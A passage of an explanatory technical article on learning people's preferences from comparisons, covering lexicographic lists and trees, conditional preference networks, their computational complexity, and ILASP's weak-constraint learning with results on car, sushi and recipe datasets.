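| 1 | yellow desktop, reader | black desktop, writer |
| 2 | black laptop, reader | yellow desktop, reader |
| 3 | black laptop, writer | yellow desktop, reader |
| 4 | yellow laptop, writer | black laptop, reader |

The algorithm counts how many comparisons each attribute would get wrong on its own. Type gets none wrong, colour gets two wrong (2 and 3) and drive gets one wrong (1). So the algorithm puts type first and deletes comparisons 2 and 3, which type decides. On the remaining two, colour gets none wrong and drive gets one wrong, so colour comes second. Colour decides both, which leaves drive for last. The list "type, colour, drive" fits all four comparisons.

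If any list fits all the comparisons, this procedure finds one. The top attribute of a fitting list makes no mistakes, so there is always an attribute to choose. Choosing a different attribute that makes no mistakes is also safe, because the list would still fit if we moved that attribute to the top. It would decide some comparisons correctly, and the rest of the list would decide the others as before. The procedure runs in polynomial time because each round only counts the mistakes for each remaining attribute.

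Recounting after each choice is essential. Take-the-best, a decision rule from psychology, scores each attribute only once. The score is the share of comparisons the attribute gets right, among those where the options differ on that attribute. Type scores 2/2, drive 2/3 and colour 2/4, so take-the-best puts drive above colour and gets comparison 1 wrong. Schmitt and Martignon use data with this pattern to show that take-the-best can fail to find a perfect list when one exists.

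The algorithm can also learn the preferred values. It looks for an attribute on which all the remaining comparisons favour the same value, instead of counting mistakes. In the example, this again gives type first, with laptops preferred, and then colour, with yellow preferred. No comparisons remain to show which drive the person prefers.

### When no list fits

Suppose that the same person also prefers a yellow desktop with a writer to a black laptop with a writer. Comparison 2 requires type to come above colour, but this fifth comparison requires colour to come above type, so every list now has at least one violation:

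| Order of importance | Comparisons violated |
|---|---|
| type, colour, drive | 5 |
| type, drive, colour | 1, 5 |
| colour, type, drive | 2, 3 |
| colour, drive, type | 2, 3 |
| drive, type, colour | 1, 5 |
| drive, colour, type | 1, 2 |

The greedy algorithm may miss the best list. Type and drive each get one comparison wrong at the start, and if the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of drive, its final list violates two comparisons instead of one.

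Three attributes have only six orders, but with many attributes the search becomes hard. Schmitt and Martignon prove that finding the list with the fewest violations is NP-hard, by translating the vertex cover problem into it. In that problem, one has to choose as few points of a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. The translation uses one attribute for each point and an extra attribute z. A base option has the good value on every attribute except z. There are two kinds of comparison:

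- For each point, the person prefers an option that is bad only on that point's attribute to the base option. A list gets this right only if z comes above the point's attribute.
- For each link, the person prefers the base option to one that is bad only on the attributes of the link's two ends. A list gets this right only if at least one of those two attributes comes above z.

Each attribute above z adds one violation, and so does each link with neither end above z. Putting the points of a smallest cover above z and all the others below it gives the fewest violations.

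The comparisons in this proof contain no cycles, so a computer could quickly sort the options into a ranking that satisfies them all. The problem can therefore be hard even when the person has never contradicted herself, if her preferences don't follow a list.

Approximation is hard too. The greedy algorithm never has more than n times the minimum number of violations, but it can come close to that limit. In one example with six attributes and six comparisons, it gets all six wrong, while the best list gets only two wrong. Schmitt and Martignon also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee staying within a constant multiple of the minimum unless P = NP. Rankings are easier to approximate, at least when people have compared every pair, because simple methods then guarantee a factor of 4 or 5. Choosing the more popular value of each attribute in turn guarantees a list that gets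 at least half of the comparisons right, but guessing would do as well on average.

### Exact search over sets of attributes

Moussa and Liu find the best list by dynamic programming, much like the subset method for rankings but with attributes in place of options. For a set S of attributes, let T(S) be the largest number of comparisons that a list of those attributes can get right. Some attribute X comes last in the list. It decides only the comparisons in which the two options agree on all the other attributes in S, and the order of those other attributes makes no difference to this. So

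$$T(S) = \max_{X \in S} \big[\, T(S \setminus \{X\}) + c(X,\, S \setminus \{X\}) \,\big],$$

where c(X, R) is the largest number of comparisons that X can get right among those whose options agree on every attribute in R. If X has several values, such as five colours, calculating c means finding a minimum-violation ranking of the values. Moussa and Liu do this with a second dynamic program.

With n attributes of up to x values each and m comparisons, the running time is proportional to n2ⁿ(m + x²2ˣ). Ten attributes with five values each allow about 2 × 10²⁷ different lists, but for a million comparisons the formula gives only about 10¹⁰ steps. Twenty attributes would take about 2,000 times as long as ten, while doubling the number of comparisons would at most double the time.

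Moussa and Liu tested the method on artificial data with ten attributes of five values each, which makes almost ten million options. They generated comparisons from a hidden random list and reversed 15% of them. They used datasets of a thousand to a million comparisons, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, and ran each size five times. They compared the exact method with a greedy one and with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm starts with 100 random lists. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the 50 that fit best and makes new lists from them by shuffling the order of the attributes or the values of one attribute.

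The exact method predicted the test comparisons best, the genetic algorithm came within 1% of it, and the greedy method came last. Even the hidden list would have predicted only about 85% of the test comparisons, because some of them had been reversed too. The exact method was faster than the genetic algorithm on every dataset, and the greedy method was the fastest except on very large datasets. At ten attributes, there was therefore little reason to use an approximate method. Because the data were generated from lists, the experiment measures how well each method recovers a list from noisy answers, but does not show that real preferences follow lists.

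Learning priority rules from sales records is much easier. A rule here is an order of attributes with a preferred value for each. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) prove that an algorithm can find the rule that ranks purchased products highest on average in polynomial time. With yes-or-no attributes, sorting the attributes is enough. If a purchased product has the less preferred value on the top attribute, this puts half of all possible products ahead of it. A less preferred value on the second attribute puts another quarter ahead, and so on. In the best rule, therefore, the more common value of each attribute is the preferred one, and the attributes with the most one-sided sales come first. But people also buy things because of advertising or because their favourite is out of stock, and this method counts those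 sales as preferences too.

### Conclusions that hold for every consistent list

A few comparisons usually fit many lists, and choosing one of them means guessing about the rest. Wilson and George (2017), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, instead work out which further preferences hold in every list that fits. In their example, a traveller chooses flights by airline (KLM or LAN), time (day or night) and class (economy or business), and makes two statements:

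- A KLM day flight in economy is better than a KLM night flight in business.
- A KLM night flight in business is at least as good as a LAN day flight in economy.

The first statement means that the more important of time and class favours the day flight in economy. If airline were less important than that attribute, the traveller would have preferred the LAN flight in the second statement. So airline must be the most important attribute, with KLM preferred. She must also prefer a LAN day flight in economy to a LAN night flight in business, although she has never compared two LAN flights.

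The method tests whether a preference follows from the statements by adding its opposite to them and checking whether any list still fits. If none does, the preference follows. Wilson and George show that a greedy algorithm can do this check in polynomial time for a fairly rich set of statements, including comparisons that mention only some of the attributes. The method relies on error-free answers, because if no list fits the original statements, every conclusion follows from them, along with its opposite.

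### Lexicographic trees

Booth and colleagues describe a buyer who always prefers a laptop to a desktop. For laptops, colour matters next, and she prefers yellow. For desktops, the drive matters more than the colour, and her preferred colour is black. No list can describe these preferences, because both the order of importance and the preferred colour depend on the type of computer.

A lexicographic tree can represent priorities and preferences that depend on the values of more important attributes. Each node has an attribute and a preferred order of its values, and there can be a separate branch for each value. To compare two options, one follows the branches from the top to the first node where the options differ, and the option with the better value there is preferred. Three yes-or-no attributes describe eight options, which have 40,320 possible rankings. Lexicographic lists, which fix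 the order of the attributes and of each attribute's values, can represent 48 of these rankings, while trees can represent 1,536.

The greedy algorithm works for trees with one change. After placing an attribute, it can split the remaining comparisons by that attribute's value and handle each group separately. Suppose the buyer chooses yellow over black between two laptops and black over yellow between two desktops, with the same drive each time. Type decides neither comparison, since both options have the same type. But putting type at the top separates the laptops from the desktops, and colour can then decide each group correctly.

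Whether this finds a tree that fits error-free answers depends on what may vary between branches:

| | Preferred values known | Preferred values unknown but the same on every branch | Preferred values can differ by branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of importance | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Order can differ by branch | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |

The exception is when branches can have different orders of importance but must share the same preferred values. A choice that fits the answers on one branch can then make it impossible to fit those on another. Suppose that among laptops the buyer prefers a yellow one with a writer both to a black one with a reader and to a yellow one with a reader. Among desktops she prefers black with a reader to yellow with a writer, and black with a writer to yellow with a reader. The desktop answers require black to be the preferred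 colour. But an algorithm that starts with the laptops may put colour first and make yellow the preferred colour, and then no order of importance fits the desktop answers. Putting the drive first for laptops would have allowed it to fit all the answers.

Finding the tree with the fewest violations is NP-hard in all six cases. Trees also need far more data than lists. If the preferred values can depend on other attributes, the VC dimension rises from n to 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of attributes. With twenty attributes, that is 1,048,575. Booth and colleagues point out that ordinary decision trees have a similar VC dimension and often work well in practice. In the worst case, though, a learner would need about as many comparisons as there are options.

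### Conditional preference networks

When people state a preference, they usually mean that it holds other things being equal. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one that was otherwise much the same, not that any round table would be better than any square one, whatever its price or height.

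A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a collection of such statements. It has a node for each attribute and an arrow from one attribute to another if the person's preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each attribute has a table that gives the preferred order of its values for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. With twenty yes-or-no attributes that each depend on at most two others, the tables have no more than 80 rows in total.

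Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, give an example with two attributes, in which the wine depends on the main course:

| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Wine | meat | red over white |
| Wine | fish | white over red |

Each row compares only dinners that are otherwise the same. Meat with red beats meat with white by the wine table, meat with white beats fish with white by the main-course table, and fish with white beats fish with red by the wine table. These comparisons rank all four dinners and put meat with the wrong wine above fish with the right wine. Boutilier and colleagues call this effect somewhat surprising, because nobody has said that the main course matters more than the wine. It follows from the arrow, which makes breaking a preference about one attribute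 always worse than breaking a single preference about an attribute that depends on it.

Larger networks usually leave some pairs unranked. In another dinner example from Boutilier and colleagues, the soup depends on the main course and the wine depends on the soup. The diner prefers meat to fish, fish soup with meat and vegetable soup with fish, and white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. This network orders 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. It does not rank meat with vegetable soup and white wine against fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The first dinner violates the preferences about soup and wine, while the second violates only the one about the main course. The network therefore represents a partial order.

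### Finding the best option and comparing two options

A network is acyclic if one can't follow its arrows from an attribute back to itself. To find the best option in an acyclic network, one gives each attribute that depends on nothing its preferred value, then follows the arrows, choosing the best value of each attribute given the choices so far. This takes time proportional to the number of attributes. The same method works when some values are already fixed. For example, if the kitchen has run out of meat, the best dinner in the last example is fish with vegetable soup and red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to rearrange a medical record on screen. When a doctor opens part of a CT scan, the system treats that choice as fixed and finds the best way to display everything else.

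Deciding whether one option beats another can be much harder. In an acyclic network, option A beats option B exactly when one can turn B into A by changing one attribute at a time, with each change an improvement according to the tables. Such a path may change the same attribute more than once. In Boutilier and colleagues' example, a person prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and wants a red shirt if these match and a white shirt if they don't. One path starts from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt. Changing the jacket to black makes a white shirt better, so the shirt changes to white. Changing the trousers to black then makes a red shirt better, so the shirt changes back to red. A shorter path exists here, but in larger networks a search may have to try a huge number of paths.

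The problem is NP-hard even for acyclic networks of yes-or-no attributes, although some simple structures, such as trees, allow fast algorithms. Lukasiewicz and Malizia study groups in which each member has their own acyclic network. If a short path exists whenever any path does, deciding whether everyone, or a majority, prefers one option to another is in NP.

For many purposes a weaker answer is enough. For example, a shop displaying products from best to worst only needs an order that doesn't contradict the network. Boutilier and colleagues show how to find at least one permissible order for any two options in time proportional to n, the number of attributes. Sorting m options this way takes time proportional to nm².

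Networks with cycles are even harder. For example, someone may want her trousers to match her jacket but her jacket to differ from her trousers. Whatever she wears, she would prefer to change one of the two, and after four changes she is back where she started. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, prove that detecting such loops is PSPACE-complete, and so is comparing two options in a general network. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more.

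### Learning a network from comparisons

Checking a lexicographic list against a set of comparisons is quick, but checking a CP-net can be hard. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, cite a proof by Dimopoulos and colleagues that deciding whether a given acyclic network agrees with a set of answers is NP-hard. This holds even when each attribute may depend on only a few others, and when the options in each comparison differ on at most two attributes. As a result, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn such networks from arbitrary random comparisons.

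The difficulty disappears if the two options in each comparison differ on only one attribute, a pair that Alanazi and colleagues call a swap. A choice between meat with red wine and meat with white wine gives a row of the wine table directly, so there is no path to search for. Learning from random swaps takes polynomial time if each attribute can depend on at most a fixed number of others. But real products seldom differ on just one attribute, so a learner will usually have to ask for such comparisons instead of collecting them from past choices.

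The amount of data depends on how many others each attribute may depend on. For complete acyclic networks of n yes-or-no attributes, each depending on at most k others, Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension over swaps is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1. When k is n − 1, so that there is no effective limit, it is exactly 2ⁿ − 1. For twenty attributes this gives:

| Most attributes that one may depend on | VC dimension |
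|---|---|
| 0 | at least 20 |
| 1 | at least 39 |
| 2 | at least 75 |
| 5 | at least 511 |
| 19 | 1,048,575 |

Even with well-chosen questions, the number needed in the worst case is at least 0.415 times the VC dimension, by a general theorem. This lower bound is about 435,000 questions for the bottom row but only about 31 for a limit of two.

Koriche and Zanuttini's theorem covers two kinds of question. A membership query asks the person which of two options she prefers. An equivalence query shows her a complete network and asks for a comparison that it predicts incorrectly, if there is one. They showed that acyclic networks cannot be learned efficiently from equivalence queries alone, but can be when both kinds are used. The number of questions then grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes.

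Few people could find a mistake in a whole network by reading it, so Alanazi and colleagues designed algorithms that use only membership queries. They show that these algorithms need close to the minimum number of questions. That number no longer grows logarithmically, because logarithmic growth is impossible with membership queries alone. For networks in which each attribute depends on at most one other, they also give a version that tolerates a limited number of wrong or missing answers.

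CP-nets are one way to represent preferences that hold when all else is equal. Sachdev (2007), in *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories*, uses a more general language of logical rules. His algorithm for learning a person's exact preferences may have to examine exponentially many comparisons, so he turns to methods that learn an approximation.

### Trade-offs and partial orders

A priority list doesn't allow trade-offs between attributes. If a tenant's list has rent at the top, she will take a flat that costs one euro less even if it is worse in every other way. Dividing rents into a few broad bands makes this less extreme, but a flat just inside a cheaper band still beats any flat in a more expensive band.

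Continuous attributes cause a further problem because no numerical score can represent a lexicographic preference over two or more attributes that can take any real value. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, trace this result to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. If rent is compared first, every possible rent needs its own interval of scores to rank the flats at that rent, and the number line can't hold that many separate intervals. A suitable score can exist when the attributes are discrete.

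A CP-net has the opposite weakness of leaving trade-offs open. If a person likes both low rent and a balcony, and neither preference depends on the other, the network doesn't rank a cheap flat without a balcony against an expensive one with a balcony. It also can't record that rent matters more. Acyclic networks can't express some simple preferences over only two attributes. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants the wine to match the food. Given meat she prefers red, given red she prefers meat, and the same goes for fish and white. A network with arrows in both directions between food and wine represents these preferences without contradiction.

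More general statements can fill these gaps. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) describes a traveller who would rather leave now than next month, whatever the destination and means of transport, so departure time takes priority, as in a list. All else being equal, she prefers city 3 to city 1, and if she leaves now, she prefers flying to driving. These preferences don't determine whether she would rather fly to city 1 or drive to city 3. She can add a statement about both attributes: if she leaves now, she prefers flying to city 1 over driving to city 3. A lexicographic tree can do the same by putting destination and transport in one node and ranking their combinations.

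Statements of this kind can express any transitive preference, if necessary by listing every pair. But comparing two options then becomes PSPACE-hard, as it is for CP-nets with cycles.

Lists can also leave options unranked if several attributes share the same level of importance. *Learning Importance of Preferences* (Zhu and Truszczynski, 2016) studies a version in which one option beats another if, at the first level where they differ, it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If a buyer puts safety and fuel economy on the same level, a safer car and a more economical one are incomparable, regardless of the lower levels. As with learning a list, learning the levels takes polynomial time if some arrangement fits all the answers, and is NP-hard if the aim is to fit as many as possible.

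### Evidence that people use priority rules

Fargier and colleagues write that lexicographic trees are generally an accurate representation of human behaviour, and cite a 1996 paper by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. Going by Schmitt and Martignon's description, that paper is weak support for the claim. The task was to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a question of fact rather than preference, from nine yes-or-no attributes such as whether the city is a state capital. In computer simulations, take-the-best, which looks at one attribute at a time, made as many correct judgements as standard models from psychology. This shows that a person could do well with this method, but not that people use it.

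Schmitt and Martignon cite six studies from 2000 to 2004 in which other researchers tested take-the-best on people, and mention that psychologists disagreed about the approach. According to Kohli and Jedidi, marketing researchers had already studied how consumers use lexicographic rules by 2007, but had done only limited work on testing whether such rules describe consumers' preferences.

When attributes are yes-or-no, comparisons alone can't show whether someone weighs every attribute or stops at the first difference. Weighing three attributes at 4, 2 and 1 leads to exactly the same choices as checking them from most to least important and stopping at the first difference. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at how people decide, for example by recording which attributes they check before they choose.

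## Learning preference rules with logic programs

Logic programs can combine priority lists, which consider one attribute at a time, with weighted sums, which count all attributes at once. Their rules can weigh some attributes against each other, put others strictly first, and apply only under certain conditions, as when someone likes automatic cars only if they are sedans. ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), an exact method from Imperial College London, learns such rules from comparisons.

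### Penalties and priority levels

In answer set programming, each answer set is one situation that the if-then rules allow, such as a possible timetable. A hard constraint excludes some answer sets, such as timetables that put a teacher in two rooms at once. A weak constraint excludes nothing. It gives penalties, and the answer sets with the lowest penalties are the best ones. For a person planning a journey, one weak constraint might be:

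```
:~ mode(Leg, bus). [1@2, Leg]
```

The condition before the full stop holds for every bus leg of the journey. In the brackets, 1 is the penalty and 2 is the priority level. "Leg" makes the penalty apply once for each bus leg. Without it, a journey with three buses would get the same penalty as a journey with one. The penalty can also be a quantity, such as the length of a walk, or a negative number, which works as a reward.

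Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe a traveller with three such preferences. Level 3 gives one point for each walk through an area with a high crime rating, level 2 gives one point for each bus, and level 1 gives one point for each metre walked. Four journeys then have these totals:

| Journey | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
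| A: walk 500 m, then take a bus | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| B: take a bus, then walk 1,000 m through a high-crime area | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| C: take two buses | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D: take two buses by another route | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Journey B comes last because of level 3. The other three tie on that level, and A wins on level 2 because it needs only one bus. Its 500 metres of walking don't matter, since level 1 only breaks ties on the levels above. C and D are equally good.

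The language standard, *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019), defines this order exactly. Let $P_l(x)$ be the total penalty of option x at level l. Then x is better than y if there is a level l for which

$$P_l(x) < P_l(y) \quad\text{and}\quad P_k(x) = P_k(y)\ \text{ for all } k > l.$$

Higher-numbered levels therefore come first. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) first write that one minimises level 1 and then level 2, but they end the same paragraph with the correct rule, that the highest level on which two totals differ decides. Their worked comparisons give the same result under either order, so the error is easy to miss.

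The meaning of a learned rule set depends on the order in which its priority levels are read. One rule set, learned for a person choosing between recipes, penalises dairy products in first courses at level 5 and stewing at level 4. It rewards difficult recipes at level 3, meat at level 2 and vegetables at level 1. Under the standard, higher levels take priority, so dairy in first courses is this person's main concern, and vegetables matter only when recipes tie at every other level. Starting from level 1 would make vegetables the most important attribute.

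A lexicographic list is the special case with one attribute on each level. Penalties on the same level add up, which allows trade-offs. If a flat gets one penalty point for each euro of rent and 20 for having no balcony, both on the same level, a balcony is worth 20 euros of rent. Any set of these rules gives each option a fixed total on every level, so the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.

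### What ILASP searches for

An ILASP task has three parts. The background knowledge contains facts that hold for every example, such as which course each interview slot is for. The mode bias is a set of templates that determine which conditions, penalties and levels a rule may use. The examples include the comparisons, called ordering examples in ILASP. Each records that one option is better than another, or that two are equally good.

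Each ordering example also has a penalty of its own, which a rule set pays if it gets that comparison wrong. ILASP looks for the rule set H with the lowest score,

$$S(H) = |H| + \sum_{e\ \text{wrong}} \text{penalty}(e),$$

where |H| is the total number of conditions in the rules. If every comparison has a penalty of 1, the sum is the number of violations. ILASP then minimises violations plus a charge for length, which discourages it from adding a rule for every odd answer. An infinite penalty makes a comparison compulsory.

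Suppose that the traveller prefers A to B and finds C and D equally good, and that each comparison the rules get wrong adds a penalty of 1. With no rules, every journey ties, so only the first comparison is wrong and the score is 0 for length plus 1 for the penalty. A rule that minimises walking distance gets both comparisons right, but it needs two conditions (the leg is a walk, and it has a certain length), so its score is 2 and the empty rule set is better. If the traveller makes two more choices like the one between A and B, the empty set's score rises to 3, and the rule is better because its score is still 2.

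Comparisons can also involve partly described options. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) gives the example of academics scheduling interviews, where a comparison may mention only some of the slots in two timetables. A "brave" ordering example requires the right order for at least one pair of complete timetables that match the descriptions, while a "cautious" one requires it for every such pair. The two requirements are equivalent for fully described journeys, cars or recipes.

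In their experiment, Law and colleagues generated comparisons from hidden sets of one to three rules. About ten comparisons were enough to predict 90% of the preferences among 512 possible timetables. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) reports a similar test on journeys, with some of the answers reversed. With 20% of the answers reversed, accuracy was still above 90%, and learning from 200 comparisons took about a minute. With 40% reversed, accuracy fell to just under 80%. Like the tests of lexicographic lists, these used artificial data, so they don't show that real preferences follow such rules.

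### How the search proves a rule set best

ILASP doesn't try every rule set in turn. Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, explains how its more recent versions work:

1. A solver proposes the rule set with the lowest score, given what the search has found out so far.
2. ILASP looks for a comparison that these rules get wrong and whose penalty the proposed score doesn't yet include. If there is none, it stops.
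3. From that comparison, it works out a condition that any rule set must meet to get it right, such as "contains at least one of these four rules and neither of those two".
4. It checks which other comparisons need the same condition, adds the condition for all of them, and returns to the first step.

When answers are noisy, the fourth step saves many rounds because a rule set that violates the condition is penalized for a whole group of comparisons instead of one.

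The search can leave out penalties but never adds false ones, so the proposed score is never higher than the true one. Once no penalties are missing, the proposed score is correct, and no other rule set can have a lower one. Law proves that the search always reaches this point if the task is finite and has a solution, given enough time and memory.

Learning can take a very long time. Law and colleagues (2015) prove that, for answer set programs in general, deciding whether any rule set fits all the examples is NP^NP-complete. Such problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. Learning only weak constraints for fully described options is easier. The problem is then in NP, because one can check a rule set by adding up its penalties, but there may still be a huge number of rule sets to consider.

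### How the number of candidate rules grows

Every version of ILASP begins by listing all the rules that the templates allow. In an example from Fossemò and colleagues, a single template for one attribute produces eight rules. The penalty can be 1, −1, the attribute's value or minus that value, and the rule can be on either of two levels. More attributes, levels and conditions multiply this number:

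| Allowed rules | Candidate rules | Ways to choose five of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attribute, 4 penalties, 2 levels | 8 | 56 |
| 20 attributes, 4 penalties, 5 levels | 400 | about 83 billion |
| the same, and a rule may also apply to only one of five types of dish | 2,400 | about 660 trillion |

The interview example had 184 candidate rules, which form just over a million sets of up to three rules. Forbidding negative penalties halved the candidates to 92 and cut the number of such sets to about 130,000. Choosing the templates carefully can therefore save more time than using a faster computer. However, the learner cannot find a preference that no template allows.

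According to a 2020 overview by Law and colleagues, successive versions of ILASP could handle many examples and then many noisy ones, but none works well with a large space of rules. A related system, FastLAS, avoids listing all the rules, but Fossemò and colleagues report that it can't learn weak constraints from ordering examples.

### Car and sushi choices

Qomariyah and Kazakov (2017), in *Learning Binary Preference Relations*, compared logic-based learners with a statistical one on two datasets of real choices. In the first, 60 Americans each judged all 45 pairs of ten cars, which differed in body type, transmission, fuel consumption and engine size. The second contained 60 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the researchers converted into 45 pairs per person.

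The statistical method was a support vector machine, which treats each pair as a point in space and looks for the flat boundary that best separates "first option preferred" from "second option preferred". The logic-based methods were a decision tree and Aleph, an older program that learns if-then rules. Neither guarantees the best possible model. A year later, Law and colleagues ran ILASP on the same data. All the figures are averages from tests in which the learner saw 90% of a person's comparisons and predicted the rest:

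| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 83.2% | 76.0% |
| Decision tree | 74.7% | 80.9% |
| Aleph | 72.9% | 77.9% |
| ILASP | 88.0% | 84% |

Neither approach performed best on both datasets in 2017. The support vector machine was best on the car data and worst on the sushi data. Qomariyah and Kazakov still favoured logic because its rules are readable and a designer can add background knowledge.

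Aleph's rules were easy to read, but it had no way to rank them. Two of the examples in the paper are that any SUV is better than any sedan and that any automatic car is better than any manual one. If both belong to the same person, a manual SUV is better than an automatic sedan and also worse. Priority levels prevent this. For one person, ILASP learned these four rules, in order of importance:

1. Hybrids are better than non-hybrids.
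2. Automatic sedans are better than other cars.
3. Smaller engines are better.
4. Sedans are better than SUVs.

The rules rank the 3.5-litre automatic hybrid sedan first among the ten cars. The fourth rule decides only one of the 45 pairs, a 4.5-litre sedan against a 4.5-litre SUV.

Law and colleagues point out a flaw in this kind of test. If the learner has seen that someone prefers car 1 to car 2 and car 2 to car 3, predicting that she prefers car 1 to car 3 shows little. They therefore ran a harder test on the cars, in which ILASP had to predict all nine comparisons involving one car after learning from the rest. Its accuracy fell only slightly, to 86.3%. They did not run the other methods on this test.

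ILASP's lead may be due to something other than exact search. Law and colleagues suggest it could be because weak constraints can express preferences that Aleph's rules can't. The inputs also differed. Qomariyah and Kazakov sorted engines into small, medium and large, while ILASP received the actual engine sizes and could learn that smaller is better.

The sushi rankings contain no contradictions, but the seven recorded attributes may leave out something a person cares about, so Law and colleagues treated these answers as noisy too.

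### The recipe study

Fossemò and colleagues used ILASP to explain neural networks that had learned people's tastes in food. A neural network can predict choices well, but nobody can read its thousands of numbers as a list of preferences. The researchers collected each network's predictions for many pairs of recipes, then used ILASP to find a few rules that give similar predictions.

The researchers took the 100 most popular recipes from the Italian website GialloZafferano. They described each by its type, cost, difficulty, preparation time, ingredients and cooking methods. For ILASP, they grouped the 277 ingredients into 12 broad classes, such as meat and pasta.

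Each of 54 people ranked 21 of the recipes in three overlapping lists of ten. The researchers combined these lists into 210 pairs per person and marked about 17% of the pairs as uncertain because the lists didn't settle which recipe the person preferred. They trained one network per person on 157 pairs and tested it on the other 53. The networks were right 82.7% of the time on average.

For the imitation experiment, the researchers chose the ten people whose networks were most accurate. They gave ILASP the network's answers for 45, 105 or 190 random pairs and allowed it up to five rules. The percentages below are the rules' fidelity, meaning how often they agreed with the network on 105 other pairs:

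| Input to ILASP | 45 pairs | 105 pairs | 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 72 s, 66.6% | 6,102 s, 71.6% | 22,211 s, 65.0% |
| 15 selected attributes | 64 s, 68.2% | 971 s, 73.7% | 6,802 s, 65.8% |
| 10 principal components | 4.5 s, 70.2% | 13 s, 72.4% | 25 s, 69.3% |
| 20 principal components | 9 s, 69.0% | 31 s, 71.1% | 60 s, 65.7% |

With all the attributes, learning from 190 pairs took more than six hours. Going from 45 to 105 pairs multiplied the time by 84, but going from 105 to 190 multiplied it by less than four, so the three measurements don't fit the exponential growth that Fossemò and colleagues describe. The time still grows too fast for large datasets.

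The longest runs didn't give the best rules either, as fidelity was lower with 190 pairs than with 105. The 190 random pairs happened to be less like the pairs the networks had trained on, so the networks' answers may have been less reliable.

The other rows use principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. It replaces the original attributes with weighted mixtures, called principal components, that capture as much of the variation between recipes as possible. To select attributes, the researchers kept only those with the largest weights in the first eight components, so ILASP still worked with original attributes. In the last two rows, ILASP worked with the components themselves, which made it hundreds of times faster on the larger samples.

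### Learning from people's own answers

Fossemò and colleagues also skipped the network and gave ILASP 157 of a person's own answers, testing the rules on the other 53:

| Input to ILASP | Time | Accuracy | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 selected attributes | 155,306 s | 77.5% | 5.0 |
| 5 principal components | 5.5 s | 71.4% | 1.7 |
| 10 principal components | 25 s | 71.8% | 1.9 |
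| 20 principal components | 59 s | 72.4% | 2.0 |

The run in the first row took about 43 hours per person. With the same 15 attributes, 190 answers from a network had taken less than two hours, so the number of comparisons can't explain the difference. Fossemò and colleagues suggest that the networks' answers are a simplified version of people's preferences. Law and colleagues had also found that ILASP needs more rounds when more answers are wrong. Conflict in the data slows the search, as it does for minimum-violation rankings.

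ILASP's readable rules reached 77.5% accuracy and the networks 82.7%, but the real gap may be larger than about five percentage points. The networks' figure is an average over all users, while ILASP's covers only the ten whose networks did best, and their tastes were probably easier to predict. The inputs also differed, with the networks using 36 classes of ingredients, compressed into components, and ILASP starting from the 12 broad classes.

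The fidelity figures are even less comparable because they measure the rules' agreement with a network on random pairs, many of which the person never judged. A rule set could therefore score perfectly while repeating all of the network's mistakes.

Uncertain pairs are also difficult to predict, because weak constraints give a tie only if two recipes have exactly the same total on every level. A model that never predicts ties could get at most about 83% right if 17% of the pairs are uncertain. With the selected attributes, ILASP's precision (how often its predictions of an outcome are right) and recall (how many cases of that outcome it finds) were only 49% and 51%, against 83% and 82% for the networks. It probably did badly on the uncertain pairs.

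### What compression costs

Using principal components cut the time from 43 hours to a minute and lowered accuracy by about five points. It also made the rules harder to understand. A rule that rewards meat is clear, but a component may mix meat, cooking time and a dozen other attributes, some with negative weights. To make such rules readable, Fossemò and colleagues describe each component by the few attributes with the largest weights. The explanation therefore leaves out some of the attributes the rule uses to make its predictions.

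The researchers also checked whether the learned rules matched the tastes people had stated in the questionnaire, where they rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. For each learned rule set, they built a second one with the same attributes but took each rule's direction and level from the person's ratings, giving stronger likes and dislikes higher levels. They then measured how often the two rule sets gave the same answer.

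For the rules learned from people's own answers, overall agreement was similar with 15 selected attributes (60.1%) and with 20 components (58.9%), but precision was lower with the components (25.8% versus 42.7%), as was recall (34.4% versus 42.3%). This test is lenient because it only considers attributes that appear in the learned rules, so it doesn't penalize a rule set for missing a person's strongest dislike.

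### Explaining one prediction at a time

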